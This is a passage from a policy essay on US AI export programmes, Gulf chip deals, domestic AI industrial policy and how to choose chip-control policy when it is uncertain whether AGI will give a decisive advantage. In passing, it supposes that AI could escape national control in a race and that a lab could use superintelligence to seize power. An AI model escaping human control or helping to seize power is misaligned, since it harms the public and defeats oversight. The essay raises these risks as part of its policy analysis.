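A consortium can have any number of members and any legal form. One American company, the "anchor member", submits the proposal, and American subsidiaries of foreign firms can't fill this role. Foreign companies can join as members. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" can supply most of the hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country. A Japanese company, for example, could do this in Japan but not in Indonesia.

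The commerce secretary decides whether each package serves the national interest, after consulting the State, War and Energy Departments and the White House science office. Officials consider whether the package meets the rules, advances the order's aims, and is secure against hackers and misuse. They don't score or rank proposals, and they can approve any number of them.

Approved packages go on a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. Officials may also introduce companies to foreign governments, give priority to related export licence applications, and refer deals to government lenders. The order lists possible forms of help, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, and feasibility studies.

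Approval guarantees none of this. A company still needs any legally required export licence, lenders apply their own standards, and the buyer may choose another supplier. For a Malaysian data centre that needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, being on the menu may speed up the decision, but the licence could still be refused.

The lenders have a lot of money, but little of it is reserved for AI. The Export-Import Bank had $100.2 billion of unused lending capacity in September 2025, according to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the programme. The bank's chair planned to use this capacity for minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The Development Finance Corporation has an investment limit of $205 billion but has never committed more than $12 billion in a year. By comparison,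 the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure have committed $660–690 billion for 2026. The institute wants the two agencies to reserve up to a quarter of their limits, or about $75 billion, for the programme.

### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November, Commerce named the first 33 packages (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). That is 42 per cent of the applications, though more approvals may follow. Commerce had meant to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so the announcement came roughly two months late. Commerce now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, after the order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

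The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33. Its package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud system, and includes data management from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other companies, and a platform for AI agents. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

Shortly before the announcement, the *Wall Street Journal* expected the list to include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

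Applications for "on-demand" deals opened on 30 November. Companies can now ask for help with a single sale without offering all five layers. 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese wire report, quotes the US Commerce Department as saying that these applications should respond to demand already identified abroad.

Companies deal with the programme through a new Commerce Department office, the National AI Center, since renamed the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as "the primary national gateway" for exports of the technology. The center receives the proposals and coordinates their review, but the secretary of commerce makes the decisions.

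### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a related programme, Pax Silica, which focuses more on the AI stack's inputs than on selling the stack. It began in December 2025, after a dispute over export controls that autumn. The United States had extended its controls to the foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, and ten days later Beijing threatened to control any product in the world that contained Chinese rare earths. Washington then suspended its rule for a year. Pax Silica aims to develop other sources of minerals and components, and more than 20 countries have signed its declaration, by the America First Policy Institute's count.

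The sums are small so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it would seek $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, less than 0.1 per cent of what large American companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. In August it announced a project worth up to $50 million to verify where chips, minerals and related goods come from, so that trusted shipments can move faster. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the project will start with a trial at Panama's ports. The United States and nine partners recently signed a further declaration on supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how the government will pay for and monitor these commitments.

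### The Gulf data centres

Agreements with Gulf governments cover far more computing power. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

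The latest deal is bigger. On 23 November 2026 Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Commerce values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 per chip, so the total probably includes servers or assumes the newest and most expensive chips.

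These figures are limits and plans, not deliveries. The Qatar deal was less than two weeks old in early December, so few if any of its chips could have arrived. Qatar has about three million people, so 300,000 chips would be one for every ten people. Most of that computing power will presumably serve customers elsewhere, which makes the deal weak evidence of how widely Qataris will use AI.

### Why early sales might last

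The argument for exporting American AI systems quickly is based on switching costs. Suppose a health ministry buys an American system. Its staff learn to use it, its programmers write software for it, and hospitals connect their records to it. If a Chinese company offers a cheaper system a few years later, the ministry will have to retrain staff, rewrite software and move the records in order to switch. Meanwhile, local universities have been teaching the American tools because employers want people who can use them, so the next ministry chooses them too.

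The America First Policy Institute's main example is programmers' attachment to Nvidia's software, which Sacks and Huang also use to argue for selling chips to China. Even PyTorch, a free and very popular tool for building AI, works best with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. The institute fears that China could benefit in the same way. Transsion, the largest seller of smartphones in Africa, began building Chinese models into its phones in 2025, and the institute concludes that over 40 per cent of African smartphone users now have Chinese AI by default. That figure is probably too high, since many people have older phones, and people whose phones include a model don't necessarily use it.

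China is also trying to sell complete systems. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "AI in a box" packages from Alibaba and Huawei for customers with little technical expertise. But CNAS thinks the shortage of Chinese chips limits these exports, which gives American companies a few years to establish themselves first.

### What 5G and changing models suggest

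Mobile networks are the usual precedent. Many phone companies that owned Huawei's 4G equipment also bought its 5G equipment, partly because early 5G networks relied on the 4G ones. Governments that later wanted to remove Huawei's equipment found the process slow and expensive. In 2020 Britain gave its phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, and the US Congress has provided about $5 billion to help small American carriers replace Chinese equipment. Early installation gave Huawei an advantage, although a determined government could undo it.

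The institute's other precedent is less helpful to its case, because a standard can last for decades while the profits move elsewhere. The European mobile standard GSM beat the American CDMA, which the institute considers technically better, because more companies adopted it. But the next generation of the GSM family used CDMA techniques, so the American company Qualcomm collected royalties from it, and Apple and Google went on to dominate smartphones.

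Data centres, like phone networks, contain equipment that is expensive to replace once the owner has bought it. Software that runs on one kind of chip also needs work before it runs well on another. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told American regulators that its system for spreading work across four families of chips took years and a large investment to build. Most customers could not afford to build one.

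Models are much easier to replace. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for an American model, and a Chinese one does the same job for $100,000. If rewriting and retesting the bank's software costs $300,000, switching pays for itself in four months. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of the traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, since the service is designed for switching between models, but the speed of the change is still evidence against the idea that an early lead in models will last.

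The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* says that choosing a supplier is "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place. This is roughly right for chips and buildings but wrong for most models. Applications are somewhere in between, since a chatbot is easy to replace but a system that holds every patient's records is not.

A government locked in to an American system may still pay to leave it. France put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, then moved it to a French supplier after years of controversy over whether the American government could access the data. Lock-in appeals to Washington and worries buyers because it makes suppliers hard to change. CNAS recommends common technical standards that let customers change suppliers, which would make American systems easier to accept but also easier to abandon.

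### Deals that would happen anyway

Sam Winter-Levy and his co-author Tawil made the most detailed criticism of the programme before the first applications closed. In Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they support the programme's aims but warn that it may mostly be credited with sales that companies would have made anyway. The first project that officials promoted under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already do plenty of business. Winter-Levy and Tawil would rather the programme focus on large countries that might otherwise choose Chinese systems.

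Winter-Levy and Tawil also complain that Commerce named no priority countries and barely explained what it means by the national interest. This is slightly unfair, because the call for proposals favours markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But Commerce left companies to find those markets. Winter-Levy and Tawil would require a company to identify the obstacle holding up a deal and explain how government help would remove it.

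The new applications for single deals could address part of this criticism if Commerce asks those questions. Government support can also increase exports. The America First Policy Institute cites research that found each dollar of Export-Import Bank support led to $4.50 of extra American exports. That research was not about AI, though, where sellers often have more customers than they can supply.

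A harder problem, which Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge, is that the deals that most need government help often have the weakest business case. A data centre that no bank will finance might be a strategic opportunity that private lenders have missed, or it might stand half empty.

### Moving computing power offshore

People who expect a decisive advantage worry instead that a foreign government could seize a large cluster, let China use it secretly, or threaten to cut off its power. The 100,000 chips for QAI would be enough for the kind of training that the Diffusion Rule tried to keep in the United States. A cluster in Qatar could also come under attack. Iran fired missiles at an American air base there in June 2025.

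Commerce responds that the Qatar deal has strict rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. American companies will also operate two-thirds of the chips. The America First Policy Institute considers the risk of chips being smuggled from the Emirates to China fairly low, and suggests that Commerce could require technology that verifies where exported chips are. But the institute reports that the administration has recently dropped many of its security requirements for Gulf buyers. American operators can also keep out thieves and suspicious customers much more easily than they can resist the host country's government.

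A second reply is that the Gulf has money and energy to spare, so American companies can build there sooner than at home. This is a good argument if electricity limits them. In 2026, however, CNAS researchers described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing power. If chips are the bottleneck, a data centre in Qatar moves some of American companies' computing power to a place that is harder to defend, without increasing the total.

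### What would count as success

The U.S. Department of Commerce often measures its work by the value of the contracts it has supported. Its *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports $383 billion of deals across all industries between January 2025 and October 2026, more than five times the total for the same period of the Biden administration. This total doesn't show how much the department added, because some of the deals might have gone through without its help. If nine-tenths of them by value would have, the department added about $38 billion, but if only half would have, it added over $190 billion.

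Chip sales are an even poorer measure while chips are scarce, because a chip sold to Qatar is unavailable to another customer, perhaps an American one, so Nvidia's total sales would barely change. If an American cloud company ships chips to its own data centre in Doha, they count as exports even though no foreigner has chosen an American system. A foreign buyer can also use American chips to run Chinese models. David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on the American stack, which would require much more than exporting chips.

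CNAS would judge the programme by whether other countries build their AI on American infrastructure and standards, whether public money leads to strategically important exports that private companies would not have made alone, and whether the security rules hold. This means looking at countries where China has a real chance, such as Indonesia or Brazil, and seeing which side won when both made an offer. It also means checking a few years later whether hospitals and ministries use the systems, and whether they renewed their contracts when a cheaper Chinese offer was available.

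## Industrial policy at home under each belief

The US government also has to choose what to support at home. If the first country with AGI will gain a decisive advantage, the government should help build the largest possible training clusters and guard the models trained on them. If AI is like electricity, it should help factories, hospitals and small firms use the AI they can already buy.

Suppose Congress has $5 billion to spend. It could buy 125,000 advanced chips at $40,000 each, before paying for servers, buildings or power. The five largest American builders of AI infrastructure have committed at least $660 billion for 2026, so $5 billion would raise their spending by less than 1 per cent. If a factory robot costs $150,000 to buy and install, the same money would pay for about 33,000 robots, nearly as many as American factories installed in 2025.

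Private money is plentiful at the frontier, so public money adds little there. Someone who cares mainly about the frontier has more use for the government's authority than its money. The government can approve power lines quickly, move orders to the front of the queue, and help companies protect their model weights from foreign spies.

### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The best-known American plan for a state-led project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress should fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report, which defines AGI as AI that would outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

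The commission asked for the government to have the power to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to have the power to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's defence purchasing system. Manufacturers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. But Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies.

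Congress has not set up the programme. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, was still telling Axios (2025) the following February that the United States had to be the "first mover" on AGI. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year, which would be roughly $125 billion today. The five companies are now spending more than five times that, although much of it pays for serving customers.

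A state-led project could still combine the companies' chips. If three companies can each use 20 units of computing power on a training run, a combined run could use 60. If capability grows tenfold a year, tripling the size of the run is equivalent to almost six months of progress. One project would also be easier to guard than three. But the companies would stop testing different ideas against each other, and merging them could lose some of the months gained.

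Rendall and colleagues cite the proposal as evidence that Americans already believe they are in a race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons but accepts one, that the heads of AI companies, like a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons, make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. A state-led project would not solve that problem if it only moved those decisions to the White House.

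In June 2026, President Trump was open to the government owning part of the AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ownership would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not by itself pool the companies' chips or secure their models.

### How the Genesis Mission differs

A year after the commission's report, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, but for a programme with a different goal. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but does not mention AGI. It directs the Energy Department to build a platform that gives scientists computing power, government data and AI tools, and to apply it to at least 20 national problems.

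The department chose 26 goals, including fusion energy, water forecasting and nuclear clean-up. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had only one goal, and wants the department to pick fewer and set measurable targets for them.

Genesis's overall aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. That is a slow timetable for anyone who expects AGI by 2028. Judged by its aims, Genesis is mostly a programme to spread existing AI among scientists in laboratories, and some of the problems it is meant to solve concern factories, the electricity grid and the department's own paperwork.

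The funding is also much smaller than the comparison suggests. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money comes from existing agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation rather than a new budget, and that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

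The Energy Department's budget request shows the same pattern. For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, mainly to build supercomputers. But the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, so the two offices' combined budget would grow by only about $100 million. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

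Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft would allow at most $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices, about as much as the five companies spend in six hours. Congress had not passed a final budget by early December. Companies have promised Genesis another $2.5 billion, including computing power and access to models. Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

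### Skills, small firms and factories

If diffusion determines national power, the government should spend the most on training ordinary engineers, as Jeffrey Ding's history suggests, and on helping firms that can't afford experts. The US has programmes for this, but they are small and scattered.

The Genesis Mission pays for some training. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). The fellows will train in AI and a scientific field, at national laboratories and with companies. The programs will produce more elite scientists, but a furniture factory needs a technician who can make an AI system work with its machines. The White House also promotes AI lessons and a national competition for schools, but its website gives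 no budget for them.

Small US manufacturers can get advice from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres. It received about $175 million in 2025, or roughly $700 per US manufacturing firm, and the administration's 2026 budget request proposed ending it. In December 2025 the agency that runs the network announced $20 million for two AI centres, one for manufacturing. China's AI Plus programme, by contrast, sets national targets for AI adoption.

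The government has done more to adopt AI in its own work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1 a year. Agencies can easily afford that, but they still have to approve the software, connect it to old systems and train their staff.

| Spending | Amount | Belief it suits best |
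|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure by the five largest American builders, 2026 | $660–690 billion | Both |
| Federal commitments to Genesis, mostly from existing budgets | More than $5 billion | Diffusion, within science |
| AI and quantum office, 2027 request | $1.2 billion, rejected by both chambers | Both |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | Up to $800 million | Both |
| Genesis work, Senate draft for 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Diffusion, within science |
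| Critical minerals production, 2027 request | $394 million | Both |
| Advice for small manufacturers, 2025 | About $175 million | Diffusion |
| Early-career researchers | $96 million | Diffusion, within science |

The companies' spending also helps diffusion, since their data centres run AI for customers. But it doesn't help a firm where no one knows how to use AI.

### Sullivan's case for production

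Jake Sullivan (2026) wants much more public investment in factories. In *The Tech High Ground*, he argues that Americans have concentrated on inventing things first and assumed that wealth and military strength would follow, while China has concentrated on production, scale and control of "critical inputs", the materials and parts that other countries can't do without.

Batteries are Sullivan's main example. China first captured the supply chain, then began to lead in battery research as well, and now makes more than 70 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. He attributes this to engineers learning how to improve a product by making it. A country that moves its factories abroad therefore loses some of its ability to invent. China can also use its control of inputs against other countries, as it did when it cut off processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes.

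He proposes a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and deliver Covid vaccines quickly. It would build up domestic production of batteries and drones, and put robots and AI into American factories, especially small and medium-sized ones. The government would use tax credits, loan guarantees, its own purchases and price floors. For example, the Pentagon's 2025 deal with the rare-earth company MP Materials guarantees it $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material. If the market price falls to $60, the government pays the other $50, so a Chinese company can't drive MP Materials out of business by selling below cost.

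Sullivan concedes that no country can secure all its supplies. He would start with inputs that would take a long time to replace and whose loss would do immediate, widespread damage, and he would share production with allies. He is vaguer about cost. He wants federal research funding to return to its levels of the 1960s, when it reached nearly 2 per cent of national output. It is now about 0.7 per cent, so if he means the share of output, the increase would cost more than $300 billion a year.

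In the essay, Sullivan also assumes that nobody will gain a decisive advantage. He writes that "this contest has no end date", which is true only if nobody gains a permanent lead. He never mentions AGI or superintelligence there, although in his other 2026 essay, written with Tal Feldman, he accepts that even a narrow lead could be decisive. His programme would still be useful under both beliefs if a decisive advantage required huge numbers of drones and robots.

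### What both beliefs support

More electricity helps both to train models and to run the factories that use them. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres. Sullivan wants faster permits for production in general, and investment in clean energy so that AI does not cause electricity prices to soar. Tamborrino (2026) reports in *DOE budget request keeps aim on 'Green New Scam'* that the administration instead proposed moving Energy Department money away from clean energy. That is an odd choice for a government that wants data centres built quickly, since solar farms and batteries are among the quickest sources of power to build.

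Domestic chip factories also make sense under either belief, and Congress provided $39 billion in grants for them in 2022. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 would rather spend the money on chips from Taiwan, because a factory that begins construction now may open too late.

Skilled immigrants build frontier models and help ordinary firms use them. Sullivan wants to make it easier for them to come and stay, but in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. People who agree on immigration might still disagree about a secret AGI project. Foreign citizens can rarely get American security clearances, so such a project would have to do without many of the engineers who build today's models.

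### Training or use

Chips and power that train a model can't serve customers at the same time. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and put 20 into their largest training run, 40 into experiments and 40 into serving customers. To triple the run to 60 units without cutting experiments, they would have to stop serving customers altogether. Someone who expects a decisive advantage might accept that for a gain of almost six months. Someone who believes in diffusion would see it as self-defeating, because they think a country benefits from AI by using it widely.

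The sacrifice could be temporary, because the same chips can go back to serving customers when the run ends. But the companies would lose income in the meantime, and the government would probably have to replace it, which it could do through the commission's contracts.

Electricity is harder to reassign. If a region can connect only one more gigawatt in the next three years and a training campus takes it all, a new factory has to wait or build elsewhere. A DX rating would create the same conflict over transformers and other scarce equipment, since manufacturers would have to supply the AGI project before a hospital or a steelworks. For now, companies and utilities make most of these choices, and they favour whoever will pay most.

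### Secrecy or open release

A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage wants companies to guard their model weights and publish little about their methods. One that wants AI to spread through the economy has reason to encourage open models, which small firms can adapt cheaply and run on their own computers.

Genesis already faces a choice between security and openness. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* warns that models trained on sensitive government data could leak knowledge with military uses. It adds that the order acknowledges the tension between the two goals without setting out how to manage it. The Institute for Progress sees open weights as one reason for the government to build its own scientific models even though companies already lead in making them.

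The institute also suggests systems that give each user access to only some of the data and models. This would work well for a factory that needs a model's answers but not its weights. It would help less if the factory wanted to retrain the model for its own machines or keep its designs off other people's computers.

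## Choosing policy when the belief is uncertain

A government has to make these choices before it knows whether AGI will bring a decisive advantage or AI will spread through the economy as electricity did. It can't wait for proof, because a chip it lets a company sell today may still be running when the answer becomes clear. But it can work out how sure it would need to be before making each choice, and what evidence should change its mind.

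### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman divide the uncertainty into three questions with two answers each. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it remains limited for a long time and far better at some tasks than others? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? And is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using and imitating what others invent?

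The answers combine into eight worlds. The essay doesn't state which gap matters in each, but its advice usually implies one. Italicized entries are inferences for worlds where the essay doesn't discuss the policy directly.

| World | Gap that matters most | Export controls | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | Frontier lead and compute | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce them | *Less urgent than securing the frontier* |
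| 2. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | Frontier lead | Guard computing power, model weights and talent | Give allies secure access, but be selective |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Frontier lead, and adoption for defence | Useless if China has its own good chips; otherwise they buy time | Strengthen defences at home and keep AI from rogue states and criminals |
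| 4. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | Foreign markets and manufacturing | *They buy a little time at most* | Spread American systems abroad before China fills the market |
| 5. Bounded AI, hard to copy, China racing | Adoption and foreign markets, then the frontier lead | Still valuable, if they don't hinder sales elsewhere | Push AI into industry and the armed forces, and sell it abroad quickly |
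| 6. Bounded AI, hard to copy, China not racing | Adoption at home | Keep the most important technology in the United States | Welcome partners, and put safety before speed |
| 7. Bounded AI, easy to copy, China racing | Foreign markets and adoption | Little benefit, and possibly harmful | Make it a central aim of foreign policy, and license or open up safe models |
| 8. Bounded AI, easy to copy, China not racing | Foreign markets | *Little benefit* | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

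How easily AI can be copied affects chip policy about as much as whether superintelligence arrives. Export controls are worth keeping in World 5, where superintelligence never arrives, and may be useless in World 3, where it does. Someone certain that superintelligence is coming therefore still has to estimate how quickly China could copy it.

A lasting decisive advantage is most plausible in the first two worlds. If there is a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence, and it would be hard to copy in half of those cases, these two worlds have a combined probability of 20 per cent. The leader would still have to turn its AI into power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that this would not happen automatically, because AGI would have to do valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives. If the leader had an even chance of succeeding, the probability of a lasting decisive advantage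 in these worlds would be 10 per cent.

One world can also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost overnight. If superintelligence came within reach, they would also replace the question about bounded AI with one about whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous. Given how much AI has sped up research in 2026, it would be sensible to ask that question already. Segal also points out that a laboratory with superintelligence might use it to seize power for itself, whereas the matrix treats the contest as one between countries.

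No single world describes the present well. Chinese models are seven or eight months behind, so copying is neither very easy nor very hard, and Beijing mostly promotes adoption while some of its laboratories want AGI. Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials give each world a probability, choose the most likely as a base case, and test every policy against it. Officials would then check how the policy does in the most dangerous worlds, such as World 1, even if they think those unlikely.

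Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, similarly compares three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon, marathoners expect AI to spread industry by industry, and skeptics compare the boom to the dot-com bubble. A sprint could mean delaying or scrapping new fighter aircraft and submarines. If AGI then failed to arrive, the United States would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industry. If the United States followed the skeptics and they were wrong, it would have to accept Chinese dominance or pay even more to catch up. Webster prefers the marathon because it is the easiest course to speed up or slow down. For instance, the country could prepare the ground for an enormous data centre without building it yet.

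In August 2025, Webster chose the marathon partly because near-term AGI seemed unlikely. That judgement looks weaker after a year of faster AI research, though the argument for staying flexible doesn't depend on it.

### How sure one has to be

Suppose there are only two possibilities. If AGI will bring a decisive advantage, denying China chips gains the United States an amount B, compared with selling them. If it won't, denial costs C, through lost sales and faster growth of China's chip industry. If p is the probability of a decisive advantage, the average result of denial is

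p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

| Gain if AGI is decisive (B) | Cost otherwise (C) | Denial pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 83% |

In the last row, China can copy American models so easily that denying it chips gains little even if superintelligence is coming.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how two people can agree about AGI and disagree about chips. Suppose both put the chance of a decisive advantage at 20 per cent. The one who thinks denial would do 10 units of harm if there is no such advantage expects a net gain of 12 from it, while the one who thinks it would do 50 expects a net loss of 20. Much of the argument between Jeffrey Ding and Anthropic is about the size of this harm, since they disagree about how much the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

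The formula leaves out time. The cost of denial grows as China builds its own industry, so C might be 10 over two years and 50 over 15. The benefit also depends on when the race ends. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, but that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030 if trends continued. On those figures, denial would do more to keep China out of a race that ended in 2030 than out of one about to end.

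*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chip policy comes too late if AGI is near, and that if AGI is far off, whoever benefits most from AI will win. After a discussion with readers, its author conceded that export controls probably would matter, though chip production policies might not.

The formula also assumes that the United States would benefit from getting AGI first. If it had an even chance of losing control of its AI, and winning would then be worth nothing, B would fall from 100 to 50 and the first two thresholds would rise to 17 and 50 per cent. Denial might also make China more likely to attack, which would lower B further. But denial also slows Chinese adoption, and if that benefit outweighed the lost sales, C would be negative and denial would be worthwhile at any probability.

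The US government can also choose a policy between banning chip sales to China and allowing them without limits. It can allow sales of older chips, limit the number sold, or let Chinese companies rent chips that it can have switched off.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Worryingly, the formula could be used to justify almost any policy by imagining large enough stakes. If B is a million and C is 50, denial is worthwhile even if the chance of a decisive advantage is only about one in 20,000. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises Pascal an astronomical reward for handing over his money. The promise is almost certainly false, but multiplying the tiny chance that it is true by the huge reward seems to make paying worthwhile.

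*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people sensibly guard against very small risks all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet airlines train every pilot to land without one. The post suggests that a risk above one in a million is never too small to consider. A 1 per cent chance that AGI would be decisive is 10,000 times that threshold.

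The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because airlines know from millions of flights how often engines fail, while nobody has any record of superintelligence. An estimate of 1 per cent could easily be ten times too high or too low. One reader of the post would therefore distrust a small probability unless solid evidence supports it.

Another reader suggests a more useful test, which is whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. Denying chips might prevent Chinese domination, but it might also lead to war or to a careless race in which everyone loses control of AI. Suppose these outcomes are equally terrible, and that denial lowers the chance of the first by a tenth of a percentage point and raises the combined chance of the other two by the same amount. The changes in catastrophic risk then cancel out, and the choice depends on ordinary costs and benefits. So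 the claim that a decisive advantage would be catastrophic doesn't justify a policy without a reason to think that the policy prevents more catastrophe than it causes.

In practice, few supporters of chip controls rely on a probability as low as one in 20,000. Informed opinion is divided. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a 2026 survey in which 46 per cent of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The other 54 per cent expected the ability to spread towards dozens of states and other groups. Only a tenth gave answers near the middle of the scale. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

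These percentages are not estimates of p, because the respondents who expected concentration would be right even if the United States and China were the only two countries able to build frontier AI and neither had an advantage over the other. A better way to estimate p is to give each step of the argument a probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold, and multiply them. If AI research has a 50 per cent chance of producing a large lead, that lead has a 30 per cent chance of giving power over rivals, and that power has a 50 per cent chance of lasting, then p is 7.5 per cent, just below the lowest threshold in the table. Raising the middle probability to 40 per cent, a change over which reasonable people could easily disagree, would put p just above that threshold, at 10 per cent.

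### Creating the race one fears

The formula treats p as a fact about the world, but policy can change how rivals behave. If the United States acts as though it is in a race, China may decide it has to race too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the problem as a game in which each of two countries either races to AGI or holds back. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume. They then lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the risks of war and loss of control, and the payoff for racing alone, because it might not bring a decisive advantage.

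| What happens | Payoff assumed by supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| A country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| A country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 each | 1 each |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Under the revised payoffs, a country that races alone does no better than it would if neither raced.

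Even after the revision, racing is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0) and no worse if it doesn't. A country therefore has reason to hold back only if doing so makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country does, and will race with probability q if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 3 × (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the exact fraction isn't meaningful.

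They think China's choice is still open. In 2025 they observed that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models had open weights. They would expect none of this in a real race. Amadori and colleagues quote a critic of the race narrative who argues that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

People who favour racing reply that restraint would not last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks any agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race because "breakout" is too easy. Each country would be tempted to start an intelligence explosion and would fear that the other was about to. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, acknowledge that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, which makes this problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum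 take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

The record since 2022 gives the objection only limited support. The United States has restricted China's access to chips and talked about winning for four years, and Beijing has responded mainly by promoting AI adoption and its own chip industry. If American behaviour can provoke a Chinese crash programme, it hasn't done so quickly. The state money that went into DeepSeek in October 2026 might be an early sign of such a programme, or it might be an ordinary investment.

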